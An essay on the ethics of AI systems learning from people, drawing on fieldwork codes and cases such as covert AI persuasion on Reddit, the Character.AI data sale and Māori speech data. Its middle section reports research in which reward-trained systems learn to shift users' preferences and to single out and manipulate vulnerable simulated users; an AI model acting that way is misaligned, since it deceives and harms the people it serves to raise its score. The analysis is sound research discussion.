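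The better record depends on what the system is for. If it has to predict whether a customer will accept a poor offer, ordinary choices are the better guide. Ellis and Huang (2026) found something similar in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, where an AI agent predicted people's choices between lotteries more accurately, on average, from their earlier choices than from their written instructions. But accurate prediction is a poor goal for a system that makes the offers itself. Even if a developer could predict perfectly that people under pressure will accept $2 out of $10, it wouldn't follow that the system should offer them $2.

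Developers could also show each participant her ordinary choices beside those she made as a trainer, and ask which set a system should copy when it deals with her and with others. Her answer could be another performance, so it would help if she had to give up something real to stand by it. If most people picked the choices they had made as trainers, and kept to them despite the sacrifice, there would be a much stronger case for treating those choices as the values they endorse.

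### Interviews with a chatbot

An interviewer can ask people for their reasons, which refused offers don't reveal. AI companies now use chatbots to interview far more people than a team of ethnographers could. Anthropic (2025) had a version of its chatbot, Claude, interview 1,250 professionals about AI at work for 10 to 15 minutes each. A few months later, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reported on 80,508 interviews with Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages, all done in one week of December 2025.

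The people who answered were not typical. Anthropic recruited the professionals through platforms where people do small online tasks for money. It recruited the larger group by inviting everyone with a Claude account, so it mostly missed people who dislike Claude or had given up on it, just as an observer misses the shy baboons that stay away. The interviewer also asked about hopes before fears. Anthropic rated 67% of these users as positive about AI overall, but in its separate study of Americans, only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. The questions are too different to compare directly, but the users' enthusiasm is clearly a poor guide to public opinion.

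The interviews did get beyond first answers. Many users began by saying that they wanted to be more productive. When the interviewer asked what that would make possible, some said they wanted more time with their families. Advocates of thick alignment want systems to record reasons like this. But most people would give that answer to such a question, and 10 to 15 minutes leaves little time to check it. Anthropic also compared the professionals' accounts with logs of Claude conversations. In the interviews, 65% described their main use of AI as collaborating with it and 35% as handing tasks over to it, while the logs showed a nearly even split (47% and 49%). The logs came from different people, so the difference doesn't prove that anyone misdescribed their own habits. For later interviews, Anthropic says it may combine people's answers with summaries of how they use Claude, which should make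 the comparison more reliable.

It is less clear whether people tell a machine more than they would tell a person. *Can AI interview?* (Rogers and Carlsen, 2026), the first direct comparison, randomly assigned only 41 university students to a text chat with either an AI interviewer or a trained but non-expert human. Students wrote about 65% more to the AI interviewer, largely because it asked more than twice as many questions. Their answers to each question were, if anything, longer with a human. Only students talking to the AI skipped questions, so a chatbot may be easier to refuse. That would be an advantage if people tend to answer a human interviewer out of politeness.

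In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), 5 of 15 participants said they felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody seemed to be watching or judging them. Others made less effort for the same reason. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) reports that most respondents in a small US panel were at least as comfortable discussing sensitive topics such as crime and personal finances with an AI interviewer as with a human. The economists Geiecke and Jaravel had AI systems interview people about French politics and about what gives life meaning. Fast Company Middle East reports that about half said they would prefer an AI interviewer again, 15% would prefer a human and 35% didn't mind. These are mostly opinions from people who agreed to talk to a machine and finished the interview.

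People may be warier when they have more to lose. *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* describes conflicting research, in which people fear a machine's judgement less but may also trust it less with their health. A person who doesn't feel judged may say more than she would want a company to keep. *Disclose with Care* (2026) tested ways to limit this with 188 people who talked to a chatbot about using AI in job interviews. They left fewer personal details in their answers when an AI tool helped them edit.

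An interview can also change the opinions it is meant to record. Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (2025) reports an experiment in which chatbots asked people to explain their political views. The participants gave richer answers than people do in ordinary surveys, but explaining their reasoning seemed to make their opinions slightly more polarised. A human interviewer asking the same questions might have had the same effect, but would have interviewed far fewer people.

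### Pizza, Christmas and autocomplete

AI systems probably have more influence on people who use them for tasks such as writing than on people they are learning from. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about topics such as a favourite food or festival, with or without an AI system that suggested how to continue. The system tended to suggest pizza as the food and Christmas as the festival. Indian participants wrote more like Americans when they had the suggestions, both in what they mentioned and in how they described it. The suggestions also saved Indians less time than Americans, partly because Indians had to correct them more.

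This shows that the texts changed while the suggestions were on the screen, but not that the writers did. Someone might accept a bland phrase about Diwali to finish sooner and still describe the festival to her sister as she did before. To find out whether the writers changed, researchers would have to ask them to write again later without help.

Experiments on other kinds of task show that AI systems can change people's judgements and opinions. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports an experiment in which 199 people classified images, half of them with advice from an AI system that made a consistent error. People who had received the advice kept making the same error after it stopped. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, some of them with a writing assistant that favoured one side. People who used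 the assistant argued for that side more often in their texts and also moved towards it in a survey afterwards. Both experiments measured the effect soon afterwards, so they don't show how long it lasts.

There is some evidence that AI systems can affect how people enforce norms. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* cites experiments in which people who had dealt with an unfair algorithm became less willing to punish an unfair human. This is roughly the opposite of what happened to the people who trained an AI system in the ultimatum game. However, the experiments with the unfair algorithm had no group that dealt with a fair or neutral one, so contact with any algorithm might have had the same effect.

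### How a system can confirm its own estimate

Influence becomes harder to notice when a system keeps learning from people it has influenced. For example, an email assistant might estimate how formal a company's staff like their messages to be, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without the assistant, they would write at 40. It learned from other companies and starts with an estimate of 60. Each month, its suggestions move the staff's writing a tenth of the way towards its estimate. It then retrains on their emails and moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards their new level of formality.

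| Months | How formally staff write | Assistant's estimate | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 42.0 | 58.2 | 16.2 |
| 5 | 46.9 | 53.8 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 49.2 | 51.7 | 2.4 |

Each month the staff close 10% of the gap and the assistant then closes 10% of what remains, so the gap shrinks by 19% (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81). Both numbers end up at about 50.5. After ten months, a developer who checks the estimate against recent emails sees an error of 2.4 and concludes that the assistant has learned the company's style. But the estimate is still almost 12 away from how the staff would have written without the assistant, because more than half of the apparent improvement came from the staff changing.

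The example assumes that nothing pulls people back towards their old style, such as colleagues who find the new one stiff. The distortion is greatest when the system influences people quickly and revises its own estimate slowly. If the assistant instead fully adopted the staff's current average every month, both would settle at 42 after the first round, and the system would do little damage.

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) includes an experiment in which an AI system's accuracy rose although the system never changed. In each of five rounds, 201 people chose to take one box or two after the system had predicted their choice. The task resembles Newcomb's problem, a philosophical puzzle in which the main prize is there only if the predictor expected the player to take one box. The system made the same prediction in every round, and participants saw after each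 round whether it had been right. When it always predicted two boxes, more and more of them took two. That may have been sensible, since leaving the second box behind earns nothing if the prize is never there. But an observer who looked only at the rising accuracy would think that the system was learning more about people.

### When changing people raises the score

The email assistant influences people by accident, but a system that pursues a high score over time may come to influence them because doing so raises its score. Micah Carroll and colleagues analysed this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Most training methods assume that a person's preferences are fixed. If the system can change those preferences, a method that rewards it for satisfying people will also reward it for making them easier to satisfy.

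Suppose a viewer rates long cookery films at 7 out of 10 and angry political clips at 4. If a video service shows her nothing but clips for a month, she comes to like them and rates them at 9 from then on. Over a year of monthly ratings, the films would score 12 × 7 = 84 points, and the clips would score 4 + 11 × 9 = 103. A system trained to maximise her ratings over the year would learn to show her clips. By the standards she had at the start, a year of clips is worth only 48. Her later ratings are still honest, because by then she enjoys the clips.

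Whether the films or the clips win depends on how far ahead the system looks. The films win by 7 to 4 over one month and 14 to 13 over two, but the clips win by 22 to 21 over three. Carroll and colleagues found that a shorter horizon can reduce unwanted influence, but only partly, and a system that ignores the long term also can't help with a goal that takes a year. They compared eight ways to define what a system should aim for when preferences change. Each either allowed influence that people might not want or made the system too cautious. For example, judging everything by people's original preferences would stop a music tutor from teaching a pupil to enjoy opera.

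Users' ratings are unlikely to reveal such influence, because they can rise or stay the same when it occurs. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people who got advice tailored to their circumstances moved their rankings closer to the AI system's, but did not rate the system noticeably better or worse. Warning people may not help much either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested a chatbot instructed to treat whatever the user had done in a personal conflict as justified. Labels changed how people saw the chatbot but did not reduce its effect on them.

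To detect influence, researchers need a comparison group that doesn't use the system, or uses a version that doesn't adapt to people's ratings. They should assign people to the groups at random and measure both groups' preferences before and after, without using the system to do so. Measuring only the system's users isn't enough, because tastes also change for other reasons. If staff at similar companies without the email assistant had drifted from 40 to 43 over the same ten months, the assistant would account for only about six of its users' nine-point change. A comparison with the version that doesn't adapt would show the effect of adapting, but would miss any influence the two versions share.

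The same experiment could separate the system's influence from the effect of knowing that it is learning. Researchers could tell half of each group that a system will train on their choices. If only the people who were told behave differently, awareness explains the change. If everyone who uses the system moves towards its suggestions, whether or not they were told, the system is influencing them. Measuring again some months after people stop using it would show whether the change lasts.

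Averages can hide harm to a few people. Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others normally. A comparison group would have to be large enough to detect effects in such small groups.

A comparison group for norms also has to be separate from the people who use the system. People who don't use the email assistant still receive its users' emails and may start to write more formally in reply, which would make the two groups look alike and hide the effect. Randomly assigning whole offices, forums or villages to have the system or not would be better, but that takes many more people and has to happen before everyone has the system.

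## Which protections from fieldwork can be applied to AI systems that learn from people?

Ethnographers and primatologists wrote most of their rules after something had gone wrong. Some of those rules could also protect people whose words and choices train AI systems, but the conditions are different.

| | Fieldwork | AI systems that learn from people |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | One village or troop at a time | Millions of people at once |
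| Starting point | The researcher arrives knowing fairly little | The system has already read much of what people have published |
| Aims | Mostly the researcher's, though sponsors can interfere | Those of the company that runs the system |
| Visibility | Everyone can see the stranger with the notebook | People may not know that anyone is learning from them |
| Forgetting | Researchers can return blood or burn notes | Developers can delete a record, but not easily what a model learned from it |

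The Yanomami leader Davi Kopenawa wants anthropologists to get permission before they enter a community. For a model trained on a forum's archive, the time to ask passed years ago. There are also too many people to sit down with each of them, and a company can change its aims or its owner after people have agreed to take part.

Another difference favours AI. Developers can decide in advance what a system should ignore, whereas an ethnographer can't help noticing things. A computer can also count how often a topic comes up without any person reading the conversations.

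### Consent on a debating forum

People on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView post opinions and invite others to argue against them. For about four months from November 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary members. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The team checked each comment for harmful content before posting it, but the forum's rules ban AI-written comments, and the team had not asked the moderators for permission.

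Members of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. In the team's draft paper, ordinary AI comments earned a delta about 17% of the time, compared with about 3% for human commenters. When another model first guessed the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from old posts, the rate was about 18%. This profiling, the most intrusive part of the experiment, seems to have made almost no difference. The comparison with human commenters is also unfair, because most of them don't invent a life story to suit their argument.

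The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the topic was important enough to justify it. The university's ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher, though it judged the risks minimal. The commission had earlier recommended changes to the experiment, but a spokesperson told 404 Media that its decisions were not legally binding (*Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*). The researchers eventually chose not to publish. In its instructions, the team had also falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users scrapped study after backlash*.

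A later experiment casts doubt on the claim that consent would have ruined the Zurich study. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) also tested covert persuasion, but participants agreed at the start to a study of known length in which they might encounter persuasive information. An alert system let the researchers step in when a conversation became unsafe. However, people who have been warned may be harder to persuade, and paid volunteers may differ from people who argue on Reddit for fun. Asking for consent would have slightly changed what the Zurich team learned, but that is a much smaller loss than having no study at all.

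The moderators told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who approach them beforehand. They contrasted the Zurich team with OpenAI, which had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum. They considered it unacceptable to manipulate members instead of just observing data. But the people whose posts OpenAI downloaded had not agreed to that test either, except through Reddit's terms of use.

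Even individual consent might not have been enough, because a member who agreed to take part could not have waived the ban on AI comments for everyone else in the thread. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the AI-written comments, argues that such experiments can also violate a community's shared norms, and suggests that future guidelines may need to include consulting the community. Moderators are an imperfect substitute for a village meeting, since members don't elect them, but they enforce rules that members can read before joining. Consulting them also adds to their unpaid work, and Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* points out that volunteers already bear the burden of protecting such forums. The university's ethics committee now intends to review such studies more strictly and to coordinate with communities beforehand, according to Research Live's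 *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

Consent therefore transfers well to experiments, which have a clear beginning, but badly to learning from everyday use. A company can ask people when they sign up, but they can't yet know what they will tell the system or what the company will want to do with it. Agreement would mean more if training were opt-in and the company asked a short question at a sensible time. The company would then learn from fewer people, who would probably be less typical.

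### Who inherits the conversations?

People can agree to one use of what they give and learn years later about another, as the Havasupai did. Users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, faced this problem when the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and their conversations became one of the assets it could sell.

*DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) describes a court filing by the US Justice Department's bankruptcy office. According to the filing, Character.AI had 12 million monthly active users, who typically spent two hours a day on it. When users asked whether their conversations were private, the chatbot promised not to share anything without their permission. But the company's privacy policy allowed it to transfer personal information if the business was sold, and the company had updated the policy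 in July while it was looking for a buyer.

State attorneys general set nine conditions for any sale of user data, and Character.ai's draft contract included none of them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). On 16 November the company signed a $10 million deal with a newly formed buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contract required a court order letting the chats move without anyone's further consent. The company's privacy assurances would expire when the sale closed, which is when users would start to need them.

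Forty-two attorneys general then objected. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) reports more than 21 million American accounts, more than 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports that some of the chats were with "therapist" characters, and that users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts in them. Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, explains that the buyer would not have had to honour requests to delete any of this. Users who had come to trust the service were in much the same position as habituated animals when poachers arrive.

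The same buyer won the auction in December with a bid of over $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) states that adults' chats will move to the buyer but that under-18 accounts and their data will not. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. The company says it is not selling data to a data buyer, because the service will continue and users will keep their characters and chat histories. This is a reasonable point, since some users would be upset to lose two years of conversations, but their attachment to those conversations is also a reason to ask them before the transfer. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Smalley that users should at least have to opt in before their data goes to the buyer.

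Excluding minors' accounts from the sale is a real gain, and the states' objections probably contributed to it, although the announcement doesn't give a reason. The exclusion may not help children who gave a false age when they signed up. It also doesn't cover the AI models, which are part of the sale and may have learned from minors' chats. Kentucky has accused the company of "retroactively repurposing user data" to improve its model, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Kentucky Attorney General files lawsuit against Character AI*. Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that the court should find out how the models were built before anyone buys them.

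In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app, delete pictures it should not have kept and the face recognition models it had built from users' pictures. A similar order here could remove much of what the buyer is paying for, leaving less for the company's creditors. Those creditors might include people the service had hurt, since at least seven families have sued Character.AI over suicides or other mental health harms.

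Limits on reuse can work for AI data, but only if they bind whoever owns the data next. Existing law may partly ensure this. Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset*, a law firm's guide to AI bankruptcies, warns that a court-approved sale may not override European or Californian privacy law. A company could also promise from the start to delete conversations if it is sold, unless the user asks to keep them. Investors would dislike this because it makes a failing company worth less.

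### Keeping Māori speech in Māori hands

Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster that belongs to five Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand, has decades of recordings of people speaking te reo Māori, the Māori language, and wanted software that could transcribe them. In 2018 it held a competition with prizes for groups that read phrases aloud, and in ten days about 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of speech. Te Hiku used this speech to build a speech recogniser that, by its own figures, is 92% accurate.

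Te Hiku looks after the recordings without claiming to own them. Under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, it grants access to projects that benefit Māori. It opposed an offer by Lionbridge, an American company, to pay people to record themselves speaking Māori. It also put its programmes on its own website to avoid handing them to YouTube. This comes close to meeting the CARE principles. The community decides about each new use, and the software gives it something it wanted by making old recordings searchable for people learning the language.

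But a licence binds only those who ask for the data. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. OpenAI listed 1,381 of those hours as Māori, more than four times what Te Hiku had collected. The true figure may be much lower, since most of the audio listed as Welsh turned out to be English. Te Hiku objected that OpenAI had used the language without asking its speakers. Whisper is free to download, so Māori developers can use and improve it, but the speakers had no say in whether that benefit justified using their language.

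Withholding data has drawbacks too. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognisers from five large American companies and found that they got about 35% of words wrong for black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The team thought the likely cause was too little training audio from black speakers. Those speakers had not refused to share data, but a group that did refuse would probably get similarly poor service. Te Hiku avoided this by building its own system, with a government grant of about NZ$13 million over seven years. Very few of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have a broadcaster with engineers and that much money.

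Groups without such resources can still share recordings on limited terms. They could lend recordings for testing only, so that developers can find out how badly a system serves the group without training on its speech. If the errors are serious, the group could license some recordings for training, on terms that let it withdraw them from later versions. Developers may have little reason to agree to this when the group is small and its speech is already on the web. Te Hiku's approach also leaves open who decides for a people, since Māori in other parts of the country might want different terms.

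### Paying people back and letting them object

Reddit licenses its users' posts to AI companies, but the people who wrote the posts get no share of the fee. Fieldwork codes call for a fairer exchange and for letting the people studied correct the researcher. Several AI projects have tried to give people a say.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit group, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. The participants proposed over a thousand statements and voted on one another's. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with those Anthropic had written for its own chatbot. A small model trained on the public's principles was about as capable as one trained on the company's and showed less bias in nine social categories. But the participants voted before they could see what a model would do with their principles, much as if an ethnographer's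 subjects had approved the research plan but never read the resulting book.

PRISM, a dataset published in 2024, contains people's ratings of actual answers from 21 language models, collected in about 8,000 conversations with 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Each person's ratings are linked to their survey answers about who they are and what they want from such systems, so developers can see whose preferences they are following. The dataset averages only 20 people per country of birth, too few to say much about most of the countries, let alone the communities within them.

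Workshops can examine people's values in more depth, but with fewer people. Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, studied 12 people who used language models as research assistants. For two weeks the participants kept diaries of moments when an answer didn't fit the situation. They then met in four workshops of about three hours to work out which of their values had been at stake and what they wanted to be able to do about it. They mostly described the failures as unexpected answers, botched tasks or social blunders, and seldom as abstract ethical violations. A questionnaire about abstract values would probably have missed many of these failures. Some participants wanted sliders or maps for adjusting the model, while others thought the right response was sometimes not to use it.

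The team recruited participants through personal academic networks, so the results are weak evidence of what other users want. It would also take 500 workshops of the same size to hear from as many people as PRISM did. Such workshops make more sense where a mistake would be serious and the users share a setting, such as a hospital or a school. Surveys could help choose the settings.

Hardly any of these projects copy the most useful rule from Kahnawà:ke, which gives the community a right of reply before publication. A developer could have a model describe a community's norms and show the description to members before releasing the model. If members disagreed with it or with each other, the developer could keep their objections alongside the description and test the model's behaviour on the disputed points. This would be much cheaper than fieldwork. But a model's description of a norm may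 not match how it acts, so members would also need to see examples of its answers. They should be paid, because they would be helping the company correct its product.

### Learning less

Hernández Tienda's team stayed ten metres away from the macaques and moved back if one came too close. Physical distance doesn't apply to an AI system, but developers can limit how much they look at, what the system guesses about people, and which subjects it learns about.

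In 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system that limits how much analysts see of the conversations they study. A model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out personal details. Clio then groups similar summaries, has a model describe each group, and discards groups that come from too few accounts. Analysts see only the descriptions of the remaining groups. In a test on roughly 20,000 invented conversations, Clio recovered the mix of topics with about 94% accuracy. But its privacy protection has no mathematical guarantee, because it depends partly on models following instructions.

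*Differential privacy* does offer a guarantee. An analysis M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's records, and any set of possible results S:

P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S)

A smaller ε gives more privacy. If ε is 0.5, no result becomes more than about 1.65 times as likely because a particular person took part. For a simple count of people, analysts can do this by adding random noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 2.8 people. The noise hardly matters if 12,000 people mention a custom, but if only 12 do, the error is typically about a quarter of the count. The people whose norms are least documented therefore get the least accurate results, and Clio's minimum group size can leave them out altogether.

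Neither method prevents the kind of harm to a whole group that the Havasupai suffered. An accurate statistic about 12,000 members of a religious minority can be used against all of them, even if no one can tell who was in the data. So when the company aggregates data, it also needs to show any sensitive finding to someone from the group before publishing it or training on it.

Developers can also have a system ask people about themselves instead of guessing. Language models can now guess personal details easily. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues had language models infer traits such as age, location and income from the posts of 520 Reddit users. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and the models worked far faster and more cheaply than people did.

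People would rather tell some facts than have them worked out, and a system should ask about these facts however accurate its guesses are. Suppose that a question causes the user 1 unit of annoyance, a wrong guess causes 10, and p is the probability that the guess is right. If a correct guess causes no annoyance, the expected annoyance from guessing is 10(1 − p), so the system should guess when p is above 90%. But if a correct guess about a pregnancy, for example, causes 2 units, the expected annoyance becomes 10(1 − p) + 2p. This is never below 2, so guessing is always worse than the 1 unit from asking.

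Asking can be intrusive too, since a question about pregnancy reveals the system's guess. It is often better to neither guess nor ask, and to give an answer that suits people in either situation, though such answers are longer and less personal. In the Zurich experiment, guessing people's traits increased persuasion by about one percentage point, so the benefit of personal inference may sometimes be small.

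The last option is to leave some subjects unlearned, which works best if developers remove the material before training. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered material about biological weapons out of the training data of fairly small language models. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing required and did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities, and even considerable further training on the subject taught them little about it. Removing knowledge after training is much less reliable. Another team found that models which had supposedly unlearned something still retained about 21% of it on average, and 83% after the team compressed them by storing their numbers less precisely.

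A developer could use such a filter for secret rituals like those in Mountford's book. But to recognise secret material by its content, the filter's builders would have to know the secrets. Custodians could more simply supply a list of books, recordings and websites to exclude, though copies and quotations elsewhere would still get through. A model trained without any information about the subject might also generate a made-up ritual when someone asked for one, so its training data should probably include the fact that the secrets exist and who keeps them. Simpson similarly reports which things people decline to explain.

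Somebody also has to decide which requests for exclusion to accept. A government might ask developers to leave out records of its massacres, or a church might ask them to leave out records of its abuse cases. As in ethnography, the case for excluding material is strong when people shared it in confidence and very weak when it is evidence of how the powerful treat others.

### Is an AI system a guest?

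A sceptic could accept everything in these cases and still think fieldwork is the wrong model. Ethnographers are guests, and guests behave well partly because they have to. Malinowski's hosts could correct him, stop talking to him or refuse to let him stay. An AI company doesn't depend on any one community like this, and a system that has already read a forum's archive doesn't need its members' goodwill. Treating the system as a guest could also make a commercial product sound like a well-meaning visitor, and encourage companies to offer a code of manners when people need enforceable rights. The Character.AI case supports the sceptic, because state attorneys general and a bankruptcy court had power over the sale and no research ethics committee did.

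Many ethnographers were not ordinary guests either, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks. Schmer-Galunder points out that anthropologists developed many of their most influential ideas largely in the service of colonial administrations, and the people they described could not easily ask them to leave. She compares AI developers to anthropologists in 1920, who were confident in their methods and mostly unaware of what their classifications were doing to people. On this view, AI developers can learn more from the harm fieldwork has done than from its standards of polite conduct.

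That record matches what has happened with AI, and none of the problems depends on whether the learner is a visitor or a product. The Zurich team deceived people who had not agreed to take part, and Character.AI proposed to pass on what users had told it in confidence. OpenAI collected Māori speech without asking the speakers. Models that underestimate the differences between societies give an inaccurate picture of people who can't easily reply.

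The sceptic is right about enforcement, and companies' ethics codes should not replace privacy law, consumer law or regulators who can order a company to delete a model. But those laws mostly protect individual customers, and many of the people affected are not customers. A Māori speaker whose voice is in Whisper's training data may never use Whisper, and a forum has no account with the company that learns from its archive. Fieldwork codes at least recognise that a group can be harmed and should have a say. Lawmakers could borrow that idea by letting a recognised body, such as a tribal council or a users' association, object to a new use of the group's data and ask a court to enforce the original terms. They would also need rules for members who disagree with that body, or it could silence the people it is supposed to represent.
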